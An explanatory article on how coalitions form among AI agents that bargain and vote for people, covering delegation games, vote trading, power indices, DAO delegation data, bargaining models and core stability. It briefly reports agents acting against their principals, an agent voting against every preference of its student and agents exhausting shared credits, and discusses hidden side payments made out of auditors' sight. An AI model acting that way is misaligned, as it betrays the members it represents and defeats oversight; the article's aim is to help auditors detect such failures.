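# Coalitions among AI agents that represent people: how they form, whether they last, and what they do to group decisions

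## What AI representatives are, and what a coalition among them is

An AI representative is an AI agent that bargains, deliberates or votes for one person in a group decision. It learns what the person wants, usually by interviewing them, and then takes part in their absence. Economists call this person the principal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a working paper on markets with AI agents, describes agents as systems that act for human principals. A plainer word is member, meaning someone who is entitled to take part in a shared decision and has an agent to do it for them. An assembly is the set of AI representatives that together make one decision for their members.

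An assembly needs a rule that turns the agents' actions into a single outcome. Majority voting is the familiar rule, but the agents may also rank proposals, or argue while a neutral drafter records where the discussion stands. The fallback is what each member gets if no proposal passes. Somebody also has to choose which proposal goes to a vote, and an agent that does this is the agenda setter.

A coalition is a set of agents in an assembly that coordinate their votes or actions by agreement, often based on an exchange. In a vote trade, also called logrolling, one agent votes for another's proposal in return for its vote. A side payment is money or tokens that an agent gives another for its vote or for joining a coalition. A winning coalition has enough votes to decide the outcome under the rule in force, and it is minimal if it stops winning when any one of its agents leaves. With three agents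 and majority rule, any two form a minimal winning coalition. All three together also win, but their coalition is not minimal because it still wins if one leaves.

A bloc is any group of agents that act alike, whether or not they agreed to. Ten agents that run on the same language model may cast the same vote without exchanging a message, which makes them a bloc but not a coalition. Their votes affect the count just as a coalition's would, but an auditor who searches their messages for deals will find none.

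People want AI representatives because finding the other party, settling terms and enforcing them take effort, and agents could make this easy for everyone. Obadia (2026) sets out this hope in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends it to a scenario in which the agents of 10,000 residents form a bargaining coalition almost instantly. Coalitions matter because under majority rule a majority decides for everyone, including the people it leaves out.

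Such assemblies exist, mostly as experiments, including four from 2026. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* covers Agent Village and its funding process, Simocracy. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class legislature. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes "pluralistic agents".

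In a typical set-up, built by Anthis and colleagues, each agent interviews its member about a question of AI policy. The agents then hold a discussion under aliases, each sending one message per round, while a separate drafting agent keeps rewriting the group's policy. In 1,000 trial runs with invented members, the output was a general policy statement, and the agents had so little to fight over that they agreed by the earliest round at which the drafter could stop. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, where more for one meant less for another, and the outcomes began to vary. Coalitions need stakes of this sort because nobody gains by assembling a majority behind a statement that everyone already accepts.

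### Representatives, mediators and simulations

AI can also help a group without representing anyone in it, by mediating among the people who are present. The Habermas Machine uses participants' written opinions and critiques to generate statements the whole group might endorse, while Pol.is collects votes and maps clusters of opinion. *Supercooperation*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report on a workshop in Seoul, describes a chatbot used by the Japanese party Team Mirai. The chatbot questions a citizen about a problem and drafts a proposal, which the party receives only if the citizen confirms the summary. These systems can take in a lot of input, but as Anthis and colleagues point out, a human still has to supply each contribution when the process needs it. The people may form coalitions, but the AI has no seat or vote to trade.

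In a simulation, the people being represented take no part. Researchers and companies build "digital twins", models that use data about a person or a population to reproduce what they might say, and test proposals on them before putting those proposals to anyone. A twin may predict well, but the person it represents cannot see or correct what it said. Low and colleagues use this to distinguish simulation from delegation, which they say requires that a human author the input, that the agent act while the human is absent, and that the human be able to inspect and correct what the agent said in their name. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a tenant committee deciding on a rent increase while an affected tenant is not in the room. A mediator would not help that tenant. A simulation might guess the tenant's view, but the tenant could not object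 to the guess.

Low and Duys argue that if members never come back to check on their agent, it stops being their representative and comes to reflect the firm that built the underlying model. They also grant that an agent may correctly predict a person's wishes and still have no authority to act on them. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on testing whether such agents are faithful, adds the practical difficulty that an agent must be able to tell when it may act alone and when it should go back and ask.

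Much of the evidence about AI assemblies comes from hybrids, in which agents represent people who do not exist. Anthis and colleagues measured what gives an agent influence in 5,947 discussions among agents of invented members. They then brought in 746 real participants, but none of them took part in a discussion with other humans. Such studies can show how agents treat one another, but much less about whether a real group would accept the result. On a ten-point scale, the participants gave 7.6 to speaking for themselves among AI agents, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to a single AI that interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. These ratings suggest that sending an agent is a fair option for people who cannot attend, but not as good as taking part themselves.

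### Two games over the same actions

When an agent acts for a member, the payoff the agent pursues is distinct from the payoff the member receives. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models both. A delegation game is a triple D = (S, u, û), where S is the set of all combinations of actions the agents can take. For each combination s, uᵢ(s) is the payoff that agent i pursues, and ûᵢ(s) is the payoff that its member receives. The agents' game is (S, u), and the members' game is (S, û). In the model, each member has exactly one agent, and only agents move. Habermolt departs from this simplification by letting members step in and correct their agents.

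Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that must each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to the car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers its value by 3 for the motorway or 2 for the beachfront road. A car may take the motorway although its passenger wanted the sea view, or it may plan too poorly to find the better route. Sourbut and colleagues call either fault a problem of control, because the agent has failed the person it represents.

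Now suppose the passengers want exactly what the cars pursue. If the other car takes the motorway, a car gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront. If the other car takes the beachfront, a car gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beachfront. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although splitting up would have given them 6 and 2, an average of 4. Each car has served its passenger, but the pair has done badly. This is a problem of cooperation, and a side payment would solve it here. If the car on the motorway gave the other car 2, both would end up with 4.

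The loss can be far larger than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its member's preferences exactly and responds to the others as well as it can, the game's only Nash equilibrium may waste nearly the whole range of possible welfare. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. For example, suppose two agents in a prisoner's dilemma get 100 each if both hold back and 1 each if both press their advantage. If only one presses, it gets 101 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets 1 more by pressing, whatever the other does, so both press and the average drops from 100 to 1.

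Both problems have occurred in practice. One agent in the Stanford legislature voted against every preference of the student it represented. In Agent Village, agents working for their own members used up the credits they all shared. An auditor who compared each agent's actions with its own member's preferences would have caught the Stanford agent but could have passed every agent in Agent Village.

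Anthis and colleagues found a somewhat similar incentive. Members who told their agents to be less cooperative pulled the group's budget closer to their own preference. The estimate is for changing one agent's instructions, averaged over the instructions the others had, so it doesn't show what happens when every member does this.

### Three households and three repairs

The two cars do badly because they fail to agree. In a voting assembly, members can also lose because some of the agents agree closely with each other.

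Households A, B and C share a building, and each has a faithful agent, so u and û are the same. The agents vote by majority on three repairs, a, b and c. Each repair is worth 5 to the household with the same letter, after it pays its share of the bill, and costs each of the others 3. The fallback is that nothing passes and everyone gets 0.

When the agents vote on repair a by itself, A's agent votes for it, the other two vote against, and it fails 1 to 2. Repairs b and c fail the same way. No agent can do better by changing only its own votes. If A's agent switched its vote on b, for example, b would pass and A would lose 3.

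Two agents can improve on it by acting together. A's agent votes for repair b in exchange for B's agent voting for repair a, and both repairs pass 2 to 1. Households A and B each gain 5 from their own repair and pay 3 towards the other, so each comes out 2 ahead. Household C pays 3 towards each repair and loses 6. The payoffs below are in the order A, B, C, along with a variant in which a repair is worth 8 to its own household instead of 5. Swapping letters gives the remaining combinations.

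| Repairs that pass | Payoffs, repair worth 5 | Total | Payoffs, repair worth 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| only a | (5, -3, -3) | -1 | (8, -3, -3) | 2 |
| a and b | (2, 2, -6) | -2 | (5, 5, -6) | 4 |
| all three | (-1, -1, -1) | -3 | (2, 2, 2) | 6 |

A repair that brings 5 to one household costs the other two 6 between them, so each repair that passes lowers the building's total by 1. The building as a whole does best when the agents make no deals, and the coalition of A and B lowers the total from 0 to -2. If further trades lead to all three repairs passing, every household ends up worse off than it would be with no repairs.

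If the household getting a repair gains 8, each repair adds 2 to the total. Voting on the repairs separately now does the damage, because everyone stays at 0 when everyone could have 2. The trade between A and B raises the total to 4, but household C still loses 6. Two votes are enough to pass a repair, and A and B have no reason of their own to let C in, since they get 5 each from two repairs and only 2 each from three. The building therefore goes without a third repair that would add another 2 to the total.

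The agents of A and B make the same trade, cast the same ballots and win by the same margin in both versions. An auditor would need the members' payoffs, not just the voting record, to tell whether the coalition had lowered the building's total payoff by 2 or raised it by 4.

An unfaithful agent in the same building does a different kind of harm. Suppose A's agent misreads its interview and records repair c as worth 1 to A, when its value to A is −3. The agent votes for c, which passes 2 to 1, and the agent's game shows a gain where the members' game shows a loss. An agent's representation error is the difference between what it does for a member and what that member would have wanted done. When A and B trade votes, C loses 6 even though no agent makes a representation error.

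The example is a smaller variant of one that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter available online as Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*. A hundred farmers pay for their local roads through a common tax. Only four or five of them depend on any one road, so each repair fails when the farmers vote on it separately. They get the roads repaired by trading votes. But a farmer who has put together a majority of 51 considers only the repairs he has promised to support, and the other 49 farmers' taxes help pay for them. His neighbours also make bargains without him, and his taxes help pay for those repairs. The roads end up in better repair, and at greater expense, than is worthwhile even for the farmers who live along them. This is the bottom row of the table with repairs worth 5.

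Without vote trading, a voter who cares passionately about a measure counts for no more than one who barely minds, and a trade between them could leave both better off. Buchanan and Tullock therefore did not conclude that vote trading is bad. Theorists and experimenters have since studied whether it raises or lowers welfare on balance, and *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews their work. In the building example, the effect on the total depends on whether a repair is worth more to its own household than the 6 it costs the other two.

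## Working out which coalitions can win and how they would share the gains

Households A and B could pass both their repairs because each household had one vote, two votes were enough, and each agent could put its own repair on the ballot. To predict coalitions in another assembly, an analyst first needs to know how many votes each agent casts, how many votes a proposal needs (the threshold), who may propose, and what the fallback is. The analyst also needs to know whether agents can make side payments and whether anything holds them to their promises.

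The entries about deals can reverse a prediction, as in the version of the building where a repair is worth 5. If the agents may pay each other, C's agent can offer A's agent 3 to refuse the trade with B. A then gets 3 instead of 2, C loses 3 instead of 6, and no repair passes. B's agent can make a counteroffer, and whether the offers ever stop depends on whether the game has a core.

Now suppose payments are impossible and promises do not bind. The agents vote on repair a first, and B's agent supports it as agreed. When repair b comes up, A's agent breaks its promise and votes against it, which saves 3 for its household. If B's agent expects this, it won't vote for repair a, and the coalition never forms.

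### Votes and voting power

Theorists describe a voting rule as a simple game, which consists of a set of agents and a rule that classifies every possible coalition as winning or losing. A winning coalition must still win when more agents join it. Most rules an assembly would use are weighted voting games. Agent i has a weight wᵢ, the number of votes it casts, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the threshold q. Such a game is usually written [q; w₁, w₂, ...], so five agents with one vote each under majority rule play [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Any three of them form a minimal winning coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

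Suppose two of the five members sign up with one service, which casts their votes together. The game becomes [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] and has only four minimal winning coalitions. The service can win with any one of the other three members, or those three can win together. Voting together changes the pair's power to decide the outcome, even though they still hold 40% of the votes.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this in 1954. In their method, the agents join a coalition one at a time in a random order. The pivotal agent is the one whose votes first bring the total to the threshold or above it, and an agent's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all orders in which it is pivotal. In the example, the service is pivotal if it comes second, when it raises the total from 1 to 3, or third, when it raises the total from 2 to 4. It is not pivotal if it comes first, because it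 brings the total only to 2, or last, because the three outsiders have already won. All four positions are equally likely, so its index is 1/2. The three outsiders have 1/6 each. When all five agents voted separately, each had an index of 1/5.

The same counting works for larger groups. If b of n members use the service and each of the others has a separate agent with one vote, the service's index is b/(n − b + 1). This formula applies when the service cannot win alone and the outsiders could win without it. Other cases have to be counted separately.

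| Assembly | Service's share of votes | Service's index | Index of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 separate agents, 3 votes needed | none | none | 1/5 |
| 2 of 5 share a service, 3 votes needed | 40% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 of 5 share a service, 3 votes needed | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 share a service, all 5 votes needed | 40% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 30 of 100 share a service, 51 votes needed | 30% | 30/71, about 42% | about 0.8% |

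Under unanimity, the pair does worse by voting together, because two separate vetoes worth 1/5 each become a single veto worth 1/4. A designer worried about shared services therefore has to check their effect under the voting threshold in use.

The Banzhaf index counts the combinations of other agents' votes in which an agent's own vote settles the result, regardless of the order in which agents join a coalition. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of delegated voting in Germany's Pirate Party, gives it as β̂ᵢ = |Wᵢ|/2ⁿ⁻¹, where |Wᵢ| is the number of winning coalitions that would lose without agent i and n is the number of agents. Dividing each agent's value by the sum of all agents' values gives the normalised index.

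With five separate agents, an agent's vote is decisive when exactly two of the other four vote yes. That happens in 6 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, or 3/8. Once the service's two agents vote together, the pair is decisive in 6 of 8 combinations, or 3/4, and each outsider in 2 of 8, or 1/4. Normalising gives the pair 1/2 and each outsider 1/6, as before. In the raw figures, the pair's 3/4 equals the sum of its two agents' earlier values of 3/8, while each outsider has dropped from 3/8 to 1/4, so on this measure the pair's larger share comes entirely from the outsiders' loss.

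The raw figures for the five separate agents, 1/5 and 3/8, differ because the indices make different assumptions about how people vote. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, citing the mathematician Philip Straffin, explains that the Banzhaf index fits voters who decide independently and the Shapley-Shubik index fits homogeneous voters. In Straffin's homogeneous case, every voter has the same randomly chosen probability of voting yes, so some proposals please almost everyone and others almost no one. Agents built on the same model may be closer to the homogeneous case than to the independent one. Neither index takes into account what the members want, so both measure only the power that members have under the voting rules.

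### How far delegated votes concentrate

The best evidence on what people do when they can delegate their votes comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are groups that run blockchain software and its treasury by voting, usually with one vote per governance token. Many use a form of liquid democracy, in which a token holder can vote directly or delegate to anyone, and can take the delegation back at any time.

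*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). On average, token holders had delegated only 17% of voting tokens, but those tokens were concentrated among the most popular delegates. Smaller holders delegated more often than large ones, and more active delegates attracted more tokens, so holders' choices were at least partly informed.

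Hall plays down the danger from "super delegates" in *What happens when anyone can be your representative*, a summary for the investment firm a16z, whose crypto research team he advises. Even the largest usually hold a small fraction of the tokens in circulation, and their share of the votes cast is large because so many other tokens go unvoted. Low turnout explains the concentration but doesn't make it harmless, because a majority of the votes cast decides the outcome. In an assembly of 100 where 15 members use one service, the service's index is 15/86, or 17%, if everyone votes. If only 40 members vote, including those 15, it rises to 15/26, or 58%.

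Newer work finds heavier concentration. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, counted how many delegates it takes to control half of the delegated votes. It took 16 in Uniswap, 13 in Compound, and only one in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). They also compared what token holders wrote in governance forums with how delegates behaved, and concluded that delegations often did not match the holders' stated priorities. They matched forum names to only 391 addresses, so that conclusion rests on a small, vocal part of the membership.

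These figures reflect both delegation and token ownership, which was already very unequal before anyone delegated. An assembly of AI representatives with one vote per member would start out equal, so the number of people behind each delegate is a better guide to how it would behave. By that count, concentration is real but much milder. In ENS, one delegate accounts for half of the delegated tokens, but it takes 21 delegates to account for half of the delegators. In Uniswap, nearly everyone who appears in the delegation records (45,664 of 49,635) had delegated to themselves.

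*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared delegates with people who vote their own tokens, across 48 DAOs. The gap between the voting power of the top ten delegates and that of the top ten direct voters exceeded 5% in a fifth of the DAOs and reached 19.5% in one, Gitcoin. The gap was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation. The 0x Protocol, which lets one account split its votes among several delegates, went the other way and ended up less concentrated.

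In the case most like a shared AI service, people gave up their votes for convenience. Four of the DAOs give more income and more votes to holders who lock up their tokens, for up to four years in three of them. Intermediaries offer to lock the tokens for customers, who get a tradeable claim and most of the income, while the intermediary gets the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that a single intermediary held 53% of the voting power in Curve, 57% in Angle, 65% in Balancer and 46% in Frax. If a simple majority of all voting power decides, an intermediary with 53% has an index of 1 and everyone else has 0. An intermediary with 46% still needs partners, but if the other 54% is spread among many small holders, its index is about 46/54, or 85%.

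*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that delegated power concentrates across deployed systems, including civic platforms and political parties as well as DAOs. It cites randomised experiments in which people gave more support to things they saw were already popular. The same effect would occur in any directory of AI representatives that ranks them by number of users.

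Concentrating votes in one delegate can make a group's decisions worse, even when everyone picks the best delegate available. In an example from *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), all voters pass their votes to the voter most likely to be right. The chance of a correct decision falls from 0.997 under majority voting to 0.731, because the group no longer benefits from the other members' independent judgements.

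### Which winning coalition forms

An assembly of five equal agents has ten minimal winning coalitions and six larger ones, and the voting rule alone gives no reason to expect one over another. William Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), holds that only minimum winning coalitions form. The winners' gains come from the losers, and each partner beyond the number needed takes a share of those gains without adding to them, so the others do better without it.

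Riker derived this principle under strict assumptions. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The players are rational, can make side payments, and know everything relevant about each other. If players were unsure who would turn up or keep a promise, Riker expected them to recruit a few more partners as insurance. Parliamentary governments often break the principle, either by including parties whose votes they do not need or by governing without a majority.

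One explanation is that parties care about policy as well as the spoils of office. Robert Axelrod argued in *Conflict of Interest* (1970) that coalitions form among neighbours on a policy scale because they have less to disagree about. He predicted minimal connected winning coalitions, which have no gaps on the scale and would lose their majority or develop a gap if any partner left. In *Coalition Theories and Cabinet Formations* (1973), Abram De Swaan assumed that each party seeks the winning coalition whose expected policy is closest to its own.

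The three theories lead to different conclusions about the assembly with the shared service. Suppose the members must decide what everyone pays each month into a repair fund. The two who use the service want the payment to be 20, while the outsiders X, Y and Z want 10, 30 and 60 respectively.

- The size principle allows all four minimal winning coalitions, since each has exactly three votes.
- Axelrod's theory leaves two of them, the service with X and the service with Y. A coalition of the service and Z would skip over Y, and a coalition of the three outsiders would skip over the service.
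- On De Swaan's account the service may want a larger coalition. Suppose that partners settle on the average of their positions, weighted by votes. With X alone the result is 16.7, and with Y alone it is 23.3. With both it is exactly 20, so the service's first choice is a coalition with one more vote than it needs.

Which theory an analyst should try first depends on what is at stake. Dividing money or credits comes close to Riker's assumptions, while deciding on one shared number or text comes closer to Axelrod's and De Swaan's.

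In 1961 William Gamson proposed that coalition partners expect to share gains in proportion to the resources they bring. If those resources are votes and the service and X divide 100, the service gets about 67 and X gets 33. In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin counted ministries in European coalition governments and found that parties received them nearly in proportion to their seats.

Gamson's rule also affects who joins. For example, if three agents have 4, 3 and 2 votes and the threshold is 5, any two can win. The agent with 3 votes would get 60% in a coalition with the smallest agent but only 43% with the largest. The agent with 2 votes would get 40% with the middle agent but only 33% with the largest. They choose each other, and the agent with the most votes gets nothing. The Shapley-Shubik index gives all three agents 1/3, since none can win alone and any two can win together. This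 is a weak point in Gamson's rule, because it is unclear why the smallest agent should settle for less than the largest when its votes are just as useful. A defender would answer that people treat proportional shares as fair and reach agreement faster by not arguing about them.

### What the agenda setter can keep

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this bargaining in 1989. It replaces rules of thumb about fair shares with a calculation of what each agent would get by refusing an offer.

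Five agents divide 100 by majority vote. In each round, one agent, drawn at random with equal chances, becomes the agenda setter (the "proposer" in bargaining theory). It proposes a division, and the agents vote on it immediately, without amendments. If at least three vote yes, the division takes effect. Otherwise a new round begins with a new random draw. A payoff received one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If δ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a payoff's value, and if δ = 0.9, each round of delay reduces it by a tenth.

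The solution takes four steps.

1. Before any draw, the five agents are in identical positions. If the first proposal passes and distributes the full 100, each agent's average payoff must be 100/5 = 20.
2. An agent that votes a proposal down gets, on average, 20 in the next round, which is worth 20δ now. It will therefore accept 20δ and refuse anything less.
3. The proposer has its own vote and needs two more. It offers 20δ to each of two agents, offers nothing to the other two, and keeps 100 − 40δ.
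4. The averages have to agree with the first step. An agent is the proposer one time in five. In the other four cases it has an even chance of being one of the two partners. Its average is (100 − 40δ)/5 + (4/5)(1/2)(20δ) = 20 − 8δ + 8δ = 20, as required.

With δ = 1 (agents don't mind waiting), the proposer keeps 60, gives 20 to each of two partners and leaves the other two agents with nothing. With δ = 0.9, the partners accept 18 each because they dislike waiting, so the proposer keeps 64 and the other two agents still get nothing.

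Under unanimity, the proposer must give a share to all four other agents, which leaves it 100 − 80δ. With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 28 and each of the others gets 18. With δ = 1, everyone gets 20. The smallest share a partner will accept is the same under both rules, since it depends only on what the partner expects from another round. The threshold changes how many agents the proposer must give a share to, and so how many members end up with nothing.

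The coalition in the majority case is a minimal winning one, as Riker predicted, but the gains are not split in proportion to votes, as Gamson predicted. Each of the three partners brings one vote, yet the proposer takes three times as much as either of the others. The proposer's advantage persists in large assemblies: with 101 agents and no discounting, the proposer still keeps a little over 50 out of 100.

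The model also provides a second estimate of the shared service's share. If the service proposes two times in five and each outsider one time in five, with no discounting, then in equilibrium the service expects 40 on average and each outsider 20. When the service proposes, it gives one outsider 20 for its vote and keeps 80. When an outsider proposes, it needs two more votes, which it can get by giving the service 40 or the other two outsiders 20 each. Either way, it keeps 60.

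The average payoffs are consistent if the outsiders choose the service as a partner a third of the time. The service then gets (2/5)(80) = 32 from its own proposals and (3/5)(1/3)(40) = 8 from theirs. The pair collects 40% of the money, in line with its votes, although its power index is 50%. The index measures how often a vote is decisive, but it doesn't account for the other agents' ability to seek votes elsewhere, which limits how much the service can charge for its own.

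These results assume that the agents' strategies are stationary, which means that an agent treats each round alike and ignores who proposed or refused what before. Baron and Ferejohn showed that without this restriction, patient agents in an assembly of five or more can sustain any division, because they can punish whoever departs from it. Software agents that keep complete logs can do this. An analyst should check whether the agents carry memory from round to round before relying on the 60, 20 and 20 split.

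### What people do in experiments

Economists have run this game with human subjects for decades. Baranski and Morton pooled the data from all the majority-rule experiments through 2018 in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* to separate the effects of group size, discounting, voting weights and communication. In most such experiments, everyone but the proposer is in the same position, so the proposer has no weaker partner to look for. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one partner would accept a smaller share than another and it takes some thought to see which, in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*.

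Alice, Bob and Carol vote on how to divide 100 among themselves. A proposal needs a majority to pass, and there are at most three rounds. Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. If all three proposals fail, they get fallbacks of, say, 10, 20 and 50, respectively. Carol seems to be in the strongest position because she has the best fallback and makes the last proposal. We can check this by reasoning backwards from the third round.

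In round three Carol would buy the cheaper vote, which is Alice's, for 10 and keep 90. In round two Bob knows that Alice would accept 10 and Carol would want 90, so he would buy Alice's vote for 10, keep 90 and leave Carol with nothing. In round one Alice knows that Carol will get nothing if the proposal fails, so she can offer Carol nothing, or a token amount, and keep essentially everything. Carol is weak in round one because her strong position in round three makes her vote too expensive for Bob in round two. Agranov and colleagues show that, apart from one borderline case, the result is the same whatever the fallbacks are.

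They ran games of one, two and three rounds with students at the University of California, Irvine, and at Caltech, whose students score higher on mathematics tests. They set the fallbacks so that a proposer who reasons correctly and knows who will propose next should take at least 95% in every game. In the one-round game the fallbacks were 5% for the proposer, 5% for one partner and 90% for the other, so anyone could see which partner would accept a smaller share. In the two-round game the fallbacks were similar, but the person with 90% never got to propose and was therefore the partner who should accept less.

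The students roughly followed the theory only when the game was simple, and even then they took less than they could have. In the one-round game at Caltech, 86% of proposals included just one partner, always the weak one, and the proposer kept an average of 77% in these. At Irvine, 68% of proposals included just one partner, nearly always the weak one. With two rounds, almost two-thirds of the one-partner proposals at Irvine went to the wrong person, because the proposers considered the fallbacks but not the order of proposing.

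Equal splits, either between two people or among all three, were more common in games with more rounds. At Caltech, they rose from 15% of proposals with one round to 25% with two and 60% with three. At Irvine, they rose from 14% to 51% to 83%. The three-round figures are for games in which someone else was due to propose next. In the accepted first proposals of Irvine's three-round games, the proposer kept 41% to 44% on average, whether or not the players knew who would propose next. In theory, a proposer should keep 67% when the next proposer is unknown and 100% when everyone knows who it is.

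A taste for fairness doesn't seem to explain how people voted. In one-round games, inequality had no detectable effect on whether people accepted an offer, once their own share was taken into account. It began to matter only when the game became too complicated for them to tell whether their position was weak or strong. The proposers were also responding sensibly to the votes they faced. Given how people voted at Irvine, the most profitable proposal kept 73% for the proposer in the one-round game, 59% in the two-round game and 51% in the three-round game. Offering an equal split also reduces the risk of rejection when a proposer doesn't know what others will accept.

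Most of the equal splits at Caltech were still between two people and left out the third. Complexity made the winners more generous to each other but helped the loser less. So an auditor who sees a coalition dividing its gains equally should still check who is outside it.

An AI agent that can easily work through three rounds has less reason to hedge, and the better mathematicians at Caltech did exploit weak partners for longer. But the agent still has to guess how the other agents will vote. If they refuse unequal offers, proposing a split of 60, 20 and 20 is a mistake, however good the reasoning behind it.

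### Inputs that are hard to know, and how errors show

The official list of votes may be wrong about who controls them. In DAOs, one person can open many accounts, and *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, a study of vote delegation, notes that this lets delegates conceal their interests. Only two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined verified the identity of people who registered to vote. The operator of an AI assembly may know its members personally without knowing that two of their agents run on the same service.

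Close votes can show that an analyst has mistaken a bloc for separate agents. Suppose the analyst lists five agents, but two of them always vote together. Six of the ten possible majorities of three contain exactly one of the two, so those six never form. If all ten were equally likely, the chance that none of those six would form in five successive 3–2 votes would be about 1%. The analyst can identify the bloc from this pattern but can't tell whether the two agents made a deal.

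Designers can give the right to propose to an agent that has no vote, like the drafting agent of Anthis and colleagues, so that no member's representative has the proposer's advantage. But if the drafter consistently favours some members, the gains will go to the same people regardless of who spoke first or cast the deciding vote. Designers also need to pay attention to the order of proposing. They may think of it as random while the agents can read the schedule in the software. In the theory, when three agents bargain, knowing the order is enough to raise the first proposer's share from 67 to 100.

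How much an agent loses by waiting is harder still to determine. Software doesn't tire of meetings as people do, so the loss is more likely to come from a limit on messages, a budget of computing credits, or an instruction to finish quickly, and these may differ between agents. The analyst can estimate the discount factor, δ, from the offers that agents accept. In the five-agent game, the smallest share a partner should accept is 20δ, so an agent that accepts 18 and refuses 17 behaves as if δ were 0.9. Since δ cannot exceed 1, this minimum cannot exceed 20. If agents keep refusing 25 and accepting 33, which is an equal share in a coalition of three, no discount factor fits. The analyst should then look for an instruction to insist on equal shares, or for an agent that overestimates what it would get by waiting.

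An agent may also have the wrong fallback on record. Suppose one round is left and a member would get 25 if nothing passed, but the agent recorded 5 during the interview. The agent will accept an offer of 10, leaving its member 15 worse off than if nothing had passed. In the voting record, this agent looks like a partner that reliably accepts low offers, so other agents have good reason to keep choosing it. The error can be found only by comparing the accepted offer with the member's actual fallback.

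A hidden side payment also shows up as a vote for a proposal that leaves the member below the fallback. Agents that meet in several assemblies, or that also trade with each other in a market, can return a favour where nobody is monitoring them. To tell a payment from a misreading, the auditor can go back to the interview. If the agent recorded the fallback correctly and accepted less anyway, the auditor can then examine the agent's dealings outside the assembly.

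## Checking whether a coalition will last

A coalition with enough votes to win can still break up, because an agent outside it may offer one of its members a better deal. For each possible outcome, an analyst checks whether some coalition has the power to replace it with another that all the coalition's members prefer. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can replace in this way. If the core is empty, then whatever the assembly agrees on, some coalition has the votes and a reason to undo it.

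If agents can make side payments, the test is a set of inequalities. Let v(S) be the most coalition S can secure for its members, and let xᵢ be agent i's share. A division is in the core if the shares add up to no more than the total available and if, for every coalition S, its members' shares add up to at least v(S).

When the five agents divide 100 by majority vote, any three of them can pass a division that gives them everything. A trio therefore has reason to change any division that gives its members less than 100 combined. Satisfying all ten possible trios would require their combined shares to total at least 1,000. But each agent belongs to six trios, so the total counts every agent's share six times and comes to only 6 × 100 = 600. No division can satisfy all ten trios, so the core is empty. In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved that a count of this kind,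 with a suitable weight on each coalition, determines whether the core is empty in any game with side payments.

The 60, 20, 20 split from Baron and Ferejohn's model is also vulnerable to a counteroffer. The two agents with nothing could offer 40 to one of the agents getting 20 and take 30 each. The split lasts only because the model ends as soon as a proposal passes.

When agents divide money by vote, a core exists only if some agent belongs to every winning coalition. Under unanimity, every agent does, and the core contains any division of the full 100 that gives everyone at least the fallback. Under majority rule, a service that votes for three of the five members also belongs to every winning coalition, because the other two can't win without it. The only core division then gives the service's members all 100. If the service votes for only two members, the other three can win without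 it and the core is empty. An analyst who finds a core therefore still has to check what each member gets in it.

### A cycle among the three households

In the building where each repair is worth 5 to its own household and costs each of the others 3, suppose the agents can trade votes but not money. Starting from no repairs, they can go round like this:

1. The agents of A and B trade votes, and repairs a and b pass. The payoffs to A, B and C are (2, 2, -6).
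2. C's agent offers to vote for repair a if A's agent turns against repair b. Only repair a passes, with payoffs (5, -3, -3). A and C are each 3 better off.
3. The agents of B and C vote repair a down. Everyone is back at 0, which is 3 better for B and for C.
4. The agents of A and B can again gain 2 each by trading votes.

This is a cycle, and no agent has failed its own member at any step. The agents cannot settle on any other package either. A majority prefers any two repairs to none, a majority prefers only one of those two to both, and a majority prefers no repairs to one. All three households prefer no repairs to all three. Each of the eight possible packages loses to another, so the core is empty.

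A majority can also gain at every step and still leave every household worse off than with no repairs. After step 2, the agents of B and C could add repairs b and c instead of voting down repair a. Each household would then get -1, which is worse than no repairs but 2 better for B and C than the -3 they had after step 2.

Side payments don't stop this. C's earlier offer of 3 to A would leave payoffs of (3, 0, -3), but B and C could then trade votes with each other and get 2 each. Any pair can secure 4, so a stable agreement would have to give each pair at least 4, or 12 across the three pairs. That count includes each household twice, so the building would need a total of at least 6, and the most it can have is 0.

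Making the repairs worthwhile doesn't help either. If each repair is worth 8 to its own household, passing all three gives every household a net gain of 2. But A and B can then gain 3 each by dropping repair c. After that, A and C can gain 3 each by dropping repair b, and then B and C can gain 3 each by dropping repair a. The building is back to no repairs, and everyone would again gain by passing all three.

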